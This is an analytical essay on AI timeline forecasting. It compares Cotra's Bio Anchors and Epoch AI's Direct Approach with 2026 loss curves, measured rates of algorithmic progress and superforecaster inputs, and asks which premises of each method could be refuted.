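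Raschka would like to see the same graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If the 2026 models lay on the curve through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, scale would explain their improvement, and if they lay well below it, algorithms or data would. Without FLOP figures, nobody can calculate an exponent from OpenAI's record or use it to estimate a compute requirement, because a curve of loss against time can only be extrapolated to a date.

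Even published totals would need careful interpretation. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic each keep pretraining one model and release it at several stages, in which case the 13 points are not 13 separate training runs. He also distinguishes 8-bit FLOP from 16-bit FLOP. Chips can do operations on 8-bit numbers at least twice as fast, so two companies could report the same total after using quite different amounts of hardware.

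### Anthropic's record

Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December 2026. The company measures loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. 机器之心 lists the values.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
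| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

This curve also flattens in 2024 and steepens in 2026, which makes a pure measurement artefact at OpenAI less likely. But the bend is much gentler. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model, so the rate roughly doubled, compared with a sevenfold increase for OpenAI. Even this slightly exaggerates the change, because the earlier models are plotted at their release dates and the last one hasn't been released. If a general breakthrough in pretraining explained OpenAI's result, a company as successful as Anthropic would probably have a sharper bend.

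Opus 5.5 is the best evidence in either record for better methods. It had a lower loss than Fable 5, which came out three months earlier, even though Opus models are smaller than Fable models. Nesov takes this as a sign that Opus 5.5 benefited from new pretraining methods.

### The same loss with different abilities

Anthropic also scored models from both companies on its internal version of the ECI. If loss determined what a model could do, models with the same loss would have similar scores.

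| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o scores 22 points lower than o3 but has almost the same loss, and Lorica attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. It still scores ten points higher than GPT-4o, so a better base model helps, though it isn't the only source of gains. Ivanov found something similar among open models, where capability at a fixed perplexity improved 52% as fast as it did at the open frontier, so about half of the progress didn't need a better predictor.

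The relation between loss and ECI scores also changes over time. Scores had risen while OpenAI's loss stayed flat, but according to 机器之心, METR found no matching acceleration in the ECI when the loss fell suddenly in 2026.

Faisal quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Larsen and colleagues illustrate the lack of an upper bound with a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. They also find it plausible that existing base models are good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If that is right, transformative AI requires no more pretraining compute than developers have already used, and the rest of the requirement is compute for reinforcement learning.

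The scores also show why the Direct Approach gives a poor central estimate, even if its upper bound holds. A forecaster in 2023 who correctly predicted a loss of 0.90 for 2025 could not have told whether the model would score 127 or 149.

Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response to OpenAI's graph, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This slightly overstates the case, because OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's programming scores, though it had smaller models that could already solve some of the problems. No one seems to have predicted the loss at which a model would first complete a day-long software task or prove an original theorem, and both are much closer to what models could already do than transforming the economy is.

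## How forecasts built on each method have fared

Cotra's 2020 report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100. Epoch AI's 2023 interactive version of the Direct Approach initially gave a median of 2036. Both medians have since moved earlier, mostly for reasons other than new findings about brains or scaling laws.

### Cotra's move to 2040

In 2020, Cotra's own median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050, close to her model's. In August 2022 she moved it to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050. Her main reason was that she no longer thought it would require a virtual worker that could do almost any remote job. She now thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce systems that could do the rest.

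The lower bar also made long training examples seem less necessary. A model can help with AI research mostly by writing code, and it doesn't have to learn unfamiliar skills as quickly as a person does. Code also contains most of the reasoning that went into it, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind it. Cotra therefore gave significant weight to training on examples that last about a second, as they do for ordinary language models. Her earlier short horizon had averaged about 32 seconds.

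She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Newer chips were about 2.5 times as powerful as the one she based her estimate on, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the rental price, and they used about 1.5 times as much of each chip's capacity as she had assumed. Together these factors multiply to nearly ten. At the growth rate she expected after 2025, an increase of that size would take about two and a half years.

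Cotra attributed most of the change in her forecast to thinking and talking more about the subject rather than to events. Her lower bar for transformative AI requires less compute because it describes a less capable model, so anyone forecasting the original virtual worker had less reason to adopt her revision. She also didn't directly raise her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be her biggest mistake.

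### Her statements in 2026

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra wrote that the software engineering forecasts she had made on 14 January already seemed much too conservative a month later. Epoch AI guessed in 2026 that her latest median was in the 2030s.

Cotra went further on 6 November, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that the company had progressed about twice as fast in the past year as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason progress was still so fast. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must then be working far more than twice as fast. Part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which hadn't sped up much, so methods must have improved two to three times as fast. Those improvements depend on experiments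 as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest ideas are found first. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Cotra had no part in METR's investigation and saw only the public report, which leaves out most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, drew a similar conclusion from the report. They all now expect AI systems to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR's evidence concerns only AI research, and that progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. Tadepalli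 adds that Anthropic's acceleration may be due in large part to extra compute for experiments.

This argument is about the speed of research, and neither side relies on the brain or a loss threshold, so if Cotra turns out to be right about the next year, that will be little evidence of whether her anchors were good.

### The Direct Approach's move to 2029

The model Epoch AI published in 2023 now has a median arrival date of 2029 for transformative AI. The probability is 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, but the forecast has a long tail, with its 90th percentile at 2084. Epoch AI describes these figures as what well-informed extrapolation would predict, not as its authors' overall views.

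The median moved seven years earlier while the scaling law stayed the same. In July 2023, Epoch AI began adjusting the compute requirement downwards because the method gives an upper bound. In August it fixed a bug that had occasionally produced extremely low requirements. In October it raised the expected growth in spending on training from 34–91% a year to 146–246%. It had based the lower range on only the largest training runs and now preferred the trend for all significant ones. Over five years, spending would grow about 11-fold at the middle of the old range and about 230-fold at the middle of the new one.

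It is too early to score this forecast. The model gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so its absence then was hardly surprising, and 2029 has not yet come. Some of the people whose measurements went into the model expect a longer wait. Ege Erdil, who helped measure the rate of algorithmic progress it uses, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and gives about a 20% chance to an explosion of AI capabilities before 2029 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

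### What Crox's scorecard found

In 2025, John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's forecast, and in a later model by Tom Davidson, with measurements from Epoch AI. The forecasts assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. The forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation, but did not account for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 1.3-fold a year and Epoch AI put at threefold. This error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Scott Alexander discusses these results in his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten.

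Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives 10^35 FLOP as the median requirement in Bio Anchors. In the table, effective compute grows at a constant rate from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 until it reaches that figure.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years needed | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2.5-fold | 29 | 2049 |
| The forecasts' rate in Alexander's account | 3.6-fold | 21 | 2041 |
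| The same, but with algorithms improving threefold a year | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Measured rate | 10.7-fold | 11 | 2031 |

The same biological requirement therefore gives a date near 2050 or near 2030, depending on the growth rate. Correcting algorithmic progress alone accounts for most of the difference between the second and last rows.

Crox got a date of roughly 2030 from Davidson's model by using both faster growth rates and a lower compute requirement, though Alexander attributes the date to Epoch AI's numbers. The faster growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034, which is only about half of Crox's revision. For the compute requirement, Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and inferred that full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, where Davidson's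 model had 10^36. The 2.5% is a guess, so this is weak evidence that the old requirement was too high.

### Where the low rate came from

Cotra wrote that she had done very little research into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much compute six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network, at recognising pictures in the ImageNet collection. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

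She then assumed slower progress, with halving times of roughly two to three and a half years. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark like ImageNet, but nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model that way, because none existed. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said the estimate left a lot of room for judgement and that some readers would reasonably adjust it towards faster progress instead.

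Cotra's adjustment explains less than a third of the gap between 1.3-fold and threefold annual improvement. Most of the gap comes from using ImageNet to predict progress in language models. Over six years, algorithms would improve about fivefold at 1.3-fold a year, about 22-fold at the unadjusted ImageNet rate, and about 730-fold at threefold a year. Cotra also capped the total gain, allowing only a hundredfold improvement by 2100 for the lifetime anchor. Algorithms improving threefold a year would reach that cap in a little over four years.

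Later researchers measured language models directly. Epoch AI collects their estimates, including two by Anson Ho and colleagues, one by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, and the one from MIRI.

| Study | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5-fold to 64-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2-fold to 40-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2-fold to 50-fold |
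| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2-fold to 400-fold |
| MIRI, 2025, overall guess | 20-fold | 2-fold to 200-fold |

All five central estimates are well above Cotra's rate, but the ranges are very wide. Most of these studies rely on guesses about how much compute companies used. They also tend to assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that this could make an estimate up to nine times too high. MIRI's figure depends partly on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers seem to have made up for inefficient methods with extra compute. When a more efficient model later matches one of these, progress looks faster than it was at the best companies.

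Comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute needs fewer assumptions. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies a two- to fivefold gain each year.

Alexander argues that the ImageNet figure is low because matching AlexNet was an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the ways to reach it with less compute. Frontier language models left more room for improvement. Scale may also matter, since the small language models that Patel and Han tested improved at close to the ImageNet rate. If scale explains much of the difference, Cotra's low rate was a fair estimate for small models, but she was wrong to apply it to training runs that were growing quickly.

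### An error that both methods share

The Direct Approach makes almost the same mistake. Epoch AI also took its rate from computer vision, from a later study that found a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. The model then multiplies the rate, measured in orders of magnitude, by a factor that Epoch AI's staff chose in a poll to allow for the difference between vision and transformative AI. The factor's median in the published specification is about two-thirds. Like Cotra's adjustment, this lowers the rate, in this case to about 1.8-fold a year.

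The forecasting record therefore isn't evidence against the biological part of Bio Anchors. Cotra could have kept every anchor and, by assuming threefold algorithmic progress a year, published a forecast in 2020 that would look very good now. If she had instead taken her compute requirement from a scaling law and kept her original rate of algorithmic progress, she could still have arrived at a date that was too late.

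Nobody knows yet whether 10^35 FLOP was too high or too low, so the anchors haven't been vindicated. Faster algorithmic progress brings the forecast date closer, but it also means that developers have already used more effective compute without producing transformative AI, which makes the lowest anchors less plausible.

### What the tournament forecasters expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gives some idea of what values other forecasters would have chosen for these inputs. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) and 89 experts discuss and forecast various risks. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and left her compute requirement unchanged.

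| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
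| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | About 2090 |

The spending forecasts made the most difference. Some forecasters thought training costs had been stable at around $10 million, or that growth at the recent pace couldn't last. Others expected cheaper chips and better methods to offset the growth of models. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 had already cost about $50 million in August 2022, two months before the superforecasters forecast $35 million for 2024. One estimate for GPT-4.5, from early 2025, is $400 million. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was too high by that estimate, but proportionally much closer than the superforecasters' figure.

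The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress of about 1.5-fold a year, which was closer to the actual rate than Cotra's forecast. But their question was about progress on ImageNet, so they weren't forecasting quite the same thing as Cotra. Some of them doubted that even progress on ImageNet could continue at its earlier pace.

Hadshar did the same with the Direct Approach. Its original median of 2036 became 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and 2052 with the experts'. Spending growth again mattered most, followed closely by algorithmic progress. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while even the lower range that Epoch AI was using at the time started at 34%.

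These runs come close to comparing only the two compute requirements. The medians of Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach were 14 years apart with their own inputs and about 25 years apart with the superforecasters' inputs. The gap widened because the same difference in FLOP takes longer to cross when compute grows slowly. But changing the inputs moved each median by more than either gap, about 40 years for Bio Anchors and 29 for the Direct Approach. In 2022, a forecaster would have improved their date more by studying company budgets than by choosing between brains and scaling laws.

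The superforecasters would probably have rejected both models. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, and the experts' median was 16%. The survey defined transformative AI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. With the superforecasters' inputs, Bio Anchors gave about 35% by 2070 and the Direct Approach gave 53%. Nobody can score forecasts for 2070 yet, but the superforecasters' spending forecast was already wrong before they finished making it, which is a reason to doubt a low probability that depends on slow growth.

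### The dispute over the anchors

Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that Cotra got most of the hard things right. In his view, more compute did drive progress, better methods acted like a multiplier on compute, and the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go. The last claim is the weakest, because it rests partly on an impression of how far AI has to go.

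Cotra's horizon measures the length of the examples a model learns from, not the length of the tasks it can do. Alexander confuses the two when he argues that recent models have ruled out the shortest horizon because they can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours without having transformed the economy. Models trained mostly on one-second examples can now do tasks that take people a day, which suggests, if anything, that long examples matter less than Cotra feared.

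Critics of Alexander's retrospective reply that the anchors produced a reasonable number by luck. One compares Cotra to a government economist whose central forecast is 2.5% growth, but who also allows for the economy vanishing because Christ returns and for it growing by ten million per cent because aliens share their technology. The extremes cancel out, yet a prime minister who read the forecast would no longer trust the 2.5%. The critic sees the nematodes in the evolution anchor as a similar sign that Cotra's way of choosing hypotheses was flawed.

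The same critic explains that multiplying rough guesses can work because their errors partly cancel. If each of five guesses is off by about a factor of two, the product is typically off by a factor of about 4.7. But if one of the five is a guess at the wrong quantity, guessing the other four well doesn't help. Averaging several anchors has the same weakness, because it reduces the error only if at least some of them are actually related to how much compute engineers need.

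This is a good objection to treating the average as a measurement. It does less damage to the forecast, which barely changes if the only anchor left is the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. But that anchor relies partly on scaling results, so its success wouldn't show that biology was a good guide. Kokotajlo says he adjusted the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet to match his own views and got a median of around 2030. Her framework evidently helped organise a forecast but did little to determine the answer.

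Another critic suspects that social pressure determined Cotra's forecast in advance, and that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed another assumption to keep the date respectable. Alexander came to doubt this because Hernandez and Brown's study was almost the only evidence Cotra had about that rate. Her 2022 revision shows that she had other choices to make, such as how capable AI must be to count as transformative, but it doesn't show that she made them to please anyone.

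Yudkowsky, who rejected biological estimates, expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and his critics and supporters mostly agree that he was right to. Alexander summarises his argument as saying that either deep learning would succeed well before the 2050s or researchers would find something better in the meantime. Alexander thinks the first is happening, while some of Yudkowsky's supporters think reasoning models are the kind of new method he had in mind. Either way, he forecast the direction of Cotra's error better than she did. But he had also guessed that models like GPT-3 would soon stop improving, and he gave no compute requirement of his own, so his success doesn't show how much compute transformative AI needs.

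Other critics had identified the weak point more precisely. Nostalgebraist noticed that Cotra's complicated model depended on a few rough guesses, including one about algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that she used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the price of compute, but a very wide distribution for the compute requirement. Her model therefore gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the median dates that many forecasters gave in 2026. In the simple calculation above, varying the rate of algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to threefold a year moves the date from 2041 to 2033 without any change to the anchors.

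## What would count against each method

Testing each method's premises one at a time is more informative than checking a forecast's date, because the date depends so heavily on algorithmic progress. The table lists the four biological premises (B1 to B4) and the four trend premises (T1 to T4), with an observation that would refute each.

| Premise | What would refute it | Has anyone observed it? |
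|---|---|---|
| B1. Researchers can put a number on the biological quantity | Human abilities turn out to depend on brain processes that take far more than 10^17 FLOP per second to copy | No. Experiments on small circuits could give some evidence soon |
| B2. Many copies of a human-level model would be transformative | Companies run such copies for years and the economy grows no faster | No. It requires a human-level model |
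| B3. Engineers need the biological quantity times a factor that forecasters can estimate | A transformative model takes far more or far less compute than the estimate | Only for the lowest estimates. A full test requires transformative AI |
| B4. Measured relations between model size and data supply the rest | Larger networks, or networks trained on longer tasks, need a very different number of examples | Yes for larger networks, though the error is small. Researchers could test longer tasks soon |
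| T1. Performance follows a regular curve in the runs measured so far | Well-tuned models of one design give erratic results | Yes for many test scores, no for loss |
| T2. The curve keeps its shape in much larger runs | A larger run with the same recipe misses its predicted loss by more than the stated error | Some fitted curves have missed and others have succeeded. Each larger run is a new test |
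| T3. The curve survives a change of method, or forecasters can correct it | A new method brings gains that no correction published beforehand allowed for | Partly, with reinforcement learning |
| T4. Forecasters can locate the score that marks a transformative model | Models with the same score have very different abilities | Yes for loss. Testing a particular threshold requires transformative AI |

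### Premises that are hard to test

Neuroscientists can measure how much computation it takes to predict a neuron's spikes, but B1 depends on how much of that detail a person needs in order to think. If imitating neurons turns out to take a lot of compute, a forecaster can reply that a machine could leave out most of the detail. Experiments on small circuits would be harder to dismiss. If a simulated circuit stopped doing its job when researchers simplified its neurons, that would count against the low estimates for that circuit and, less strongly, for the whole brain.

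Even if a human-level model existed, a failure of B2 would be easy to explain away. If companies ran millions of copies and growth stayed the same, someone could say the model wasn't quite good enough or the economy needed more time. Forecasters could prevent this by agreeing in advance on which jobs the model must do and how many years to wait for faster growth.

Researchers can test the reasoning behind B3 on simpler abilities. Cotra estimated that an ordinary network a tenth the size of a mouse brain would need about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training to learn new video games as well as a person does. Developers now use more than that to train a single model, so one could try it. Her estimate would look too low if careful attempts failed with ten times as much compute, and too high if a hundredth was enough. But the right factor for a small brain might not be right for a large one.

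Part of B4 has already failed, since the Chinchilla experiments imply that a brain-sized network would need about nine times as many examples as Cotra's rule gives. That error hardly matters in a forecast that spans 22 orders of magnitude, but her assumption that the number of examples doesn't depend on their length could matter far more.

For T2, researchers could soon test the two versions of the Chinchilla curve against each other. The published curve reaches a loss of 1.75 nats at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, while the corrected curve levels off at 1.82. If any model reached 1.75 on the original text, tokenized the same way, then 1.82 could not be the entropy of that text, and the Direct Approach would need a different value. The rest of the curve is harder to check. A run of 10^28 FLOP would cover about half the orders of magnitude between the largest Chinchilla budget and 10^35 FLOP, but companies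 have little reason to use a 2022 recipe for a run that large.

T3 allows forecasters to correct the curve after a change of method. A correction chosen after the results are known can fit any result, so it counts as a success only if the forecasters published it beforehand. That would have been difficult for reasoning models because, as Epoch AI notes, within the same few months developers increased test-time compute, used more reinforcement learning and began training models to write out their reasoning. Nobody had measured the separate effect of each change.

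The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 may not refute T2 or T3, although it appears to. If a late scale-up caused the fall, the relation between compute and loss may not have changed much. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, supports that explanation by noting that the fall came at about the same time as Spud, a model that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

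The evidence against T4 is stronger. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good base models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). If that pace continued, a loss threshold chosen in 2026 would be about 14 points out of date by 2028. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, so it doesn't depend on companies training more on code.

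A forecaster could repair T4 by letting the threshold change over time, since base-model loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in Ivanov's scores. But the forecaster would then have to extrapolate the gains from later training as well as the loss, and the 19 models cover only 18 months of those gains. Differences in how well models use extra output tokens may complicate this further. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suspects that such differences exist, which might explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend and the capability indexes did not. METR calls this a hypothesis and has reviewed it less than its usual reports.

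### A transformative model in 2028

Suppose a developer trains a transformative model in 2028 with 10^28 FLOP. This would be the most direct evidence anyone could have about the compute requirement, but it would not show which estimate was right. Cotra's estimates assume 2020 algorithms and Barnett's assume 2022 algorithms, so we would first have to convert the figure:

requirement with 2020 algorithms = 10^28 × total algorithmic gain from 2020 to 2028

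If the compute needed halves every 16 months, it halves six times in those eight years, a 64-fold gain. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the gain is 3^8, or about 6,600-fold.

| Algorithmic progress | In 2020 terms | Nearest of Cotra's medians | In 2022 terms | Barnett's central range, 10^30 to 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 30 months | 9 × 10^28 | Lifetime | 5 × 10^28 | Below |
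| Requirement halves every 16 months | 6 × 10^29 | Short horizon | 2 × 10^29 | Below |
| Threefold a year | 7 × 10^31 | Short horizon | 7 × 10^30 | Inside |
| Tenfold a year | 10^36 | Medium horizon | 10^34 | Inside |

The same training run could support either the lifetime anchor or the medium-horizon anchor, and the figures in 2020 terms span seven orders of magnitude. Choosing the rate of algorithmic progress in advance, in 2020, would have prevented a convenient choice later, but it would probably have given the wrong answer. The studies that Cotra considered had halving times of 13 to 36 months. Over eight years, those imply a 6-fold to 170-fold gain, which would put the requirement below her short-horizon median.

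Cotra assumed that the compute requirement would halve every three and a half years under the lifetime anchor and every two years under the medium-horizon anchor. At that rate, the medium-horizon median would still be about 2 × 10^33 FLOP in 2028, so training transformative AI with 10^28 FLOP that year would count heavily against the medium-horizon anchor. If the requirement instead fell tenfold each year, the same result would support it.

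Better measurements would narrow the range but couldn't give one correct conversion, because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. Bio Anchors estimates how much compute a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms. Nobody is ever likely to observe the true number, because someone would have to train such a model with those algorithms. By the threefold estimate, that would take about 6,600 times as much compute as the 2028 model, and nobody would have a reason to do it.

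The successful run would also show only that 10^28 FLOP was enough. We would need to look at failed runs to learn how much was necessary. Suppose the largest run of 2027 used 3 × 10^27 FLOP and wasn't transformative. The requirement in 2020 terms would lie between about 7 × 10^30 and 7 × 10^31 FLOP with threefold progress, or between 3 × 10^34 and 10^36 with tenfold progress. Each range is narrow, but the two are more than two orders of magnitude apart. The lower limits also assume that the 2027 model failed for lack of compute, when it might have lacked suitable data or training tasks.

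### Claims that escape refutation

An early success can't refute an upper bound. If the 2028 model took 7 × 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms, evolution's 10^41 and Barnett's ceiling of 10^40 would both still hold as upper bounds. Developers would refute them only by exceeding them and still failing to build transformative AI. If effective compute grew from GPT-3's level by 10.7-fold a year, the measured rate in Astral Codex Ten, it would pass 10^41 FLOP in about 2037. It will probably take longer, because developers can't increase their spending that quickly for so long. If they passed 10^41 and still failed, a defender of the evolution anchor could blame the training environment.

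An upper bound can still be informative. Someone who thinks AI is as likely to arrive in a thousand years as in ten should change their mind on learning that developers will probably have enough compute this century. But as Karnofsky acknowledged in replying to Yudkowsky, someone who already expects AI by 2030 for other reasons learns almost nothing from the bound.

A mixture of anchors is hard to refute because it covers such a wide range. Suppose one forecaster spreads the probability evenly over 22 orders of magnitude, about the width of Cotra's distribution. Another puts 80% on the five orders of magnitude in Barnett's central range and spreads the rest over the other 17. Both assume the same year's algorithms. If the true requirement falls in the narrow range, the second forecaster gave it about 3.5 times as much probability as the first; if it falls outside, the first gave it nearly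 four times as much. Even learning the exact requirement would therefore shift the odds between them by less than a factor of four. The result could count much more strongly against a narrower forecast if it was wrong, and more strongly for it if it was right.

Cotra expected her model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because developers might have enough compute but lack data or time for testing. She expected it to underestimate the chance in the long term, because researchers might find an entirely different path. These caveats are sensible, but they make her forecast harder to score. She also gave a little over 20% probability to transformative AI not arriving by 2100, so that outcome wouldn't refute her forecast.

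Adjustable inputs cause the same problem. With different inputs, Cotra's spreadsheet gave her a date of 2050 and gave Kokotajlo about 2030. A critic suggested that people who adjust the inputs choose a date by intuition and then look for inputs that produce it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, not the reverse. That makes the spreadsheet useful for thinking, but the arrival of transformative AI at either date couldn't count against it, because it can produce both.

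### Claims that take risks

Anyone can check a forecast of loss for a named training run within months, so the forecaster risks being shown wrong. The forecaster has to state the compute, recipe, test text and expected error before the run ends. The Delphi forecast met this standard, and an error of 2% instead of 0.2% would have counted against the method.

OpenAI has made a bolder claim about abilities. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the company expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, and that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. Its best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November 2026. At the rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. The claim is close to what T4 requires because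 it attaches a number to future abilities. For a proper test, OpenAI would also have to say in advance which abilities would count, and "transformative" would have to mean more than another impressive result in mathematics.

The biological method has also produced predictions that could turn out wrong. Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2021 that AI models comparable in size to the human brain were likely within the coming decade or so. The largest models in Ivanov's sample have about a trillion parameters, roughly 300 times fewer than Cotra's 3 × 10^14. If models are still far below that size in the early 2030s, Karnofsky will have been wrong about how fast they grow. If models become transformative while still that much smaller, that will be evidence against basing the number of parameters on the brain.

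Forecasters could make their compute estimates easier to refute by stating them for the year of the training run. Someone could predict that a model trained in 2028 will need between 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP to be transformative. A transformative model trained that year with 10^25 FLOP would refute this, and the forecaster couldn't choose a favourable conversion for algorithmic progress afterwards. But the prediction would also depend on a forecast of algorithmic progress, so a failure wouldn't show whether the fault lay in that forecast or in the biological anchor or machine-learning trend behind the estimate.

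### Combining sources that share inputs

Agreement between two forecasts is weaker evidence if they share assumptions, as the dates from Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach do. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE, a later model of AI automation, both used the Bio Anchors method to set their compute requirement. Together with Bio Anchors, they therefore provide little more than one independent estimate of that requirement.

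Suppose two sources each estimate whether transformative AI needs less than 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and each is right 80% of the time. We start with even odds, and both estimates are below that threshold. If the sources are independent, each multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

Now suppose that half the time a shared input decides both answers, so that the sources are right or wrong together. The rest of the time they are independent. The chance that both answer "below" is then

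if the requirement is below 10^32: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.72

if it is not: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.12

The odds are only 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. Someone who treated the sources as independent would put the chance of being wrong at 6% instead of 14%. If the shared input always decided both answers, the second source would add nothing and the probability would stay at 80%. Treating three such sources as independent would give odds of 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98%.

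If two numerical estimates are each typically wrong by four orders of magnitude, their average is typically wrong by 2.8 orders if their errors are independent and by 3.5 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Both methods depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, so a forecaster can fix that rate before combining them. For example, the forecaster can assume threefold progress, work out what each method implies, and combine the two results. The forecaster can then repeat this for other rates and weight each combined result by the probability of its rate. Once the rate is fixed, the methods' remaining errors are closer to independent, though not completely so.

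### Weighing inside and outside views

A forecast can be judged by its details, such as synapse counts or the slope of a curve, which is an inside view, or by the track record of similar forecasts, which is an outside view. Yudkowsky took an outside view when he compared Bio Anchors with earlier forecasts based on brains, such as Moravec's.

Karnofsky replied that the earlier forecasts don't look so bad. Because he expected transformative AI around 2060, he thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive for a technology with no roadmap, especially compared with the common opinion that it was nowhere close. But if transformative AI took until 2200, Moravec's forecast would look foolish. How accurate these forecasts were depends on when transformative AI arrives, so their record is not yet much evidence about whether to trust another one.

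Karnofsky used his own outside view to argue against Yudkowsky's expectation that new methods would replace deep learning. Deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade, so he thought it was overconfident to expect a replacement by 2040. Five years later, deep learning is still dominant, which supports Karnofsky's view so far.

If we judge the trend method by how well past trends have held up, the result depends on which trends we count. Trends over time have often failed. For example, time horizons, OpenAI's loss and algorithmic efficiency all improved faster than forecasters would have expected. These are not three independent pieces of evidence against the method, because growing investment in AI may have contributed to all of them.

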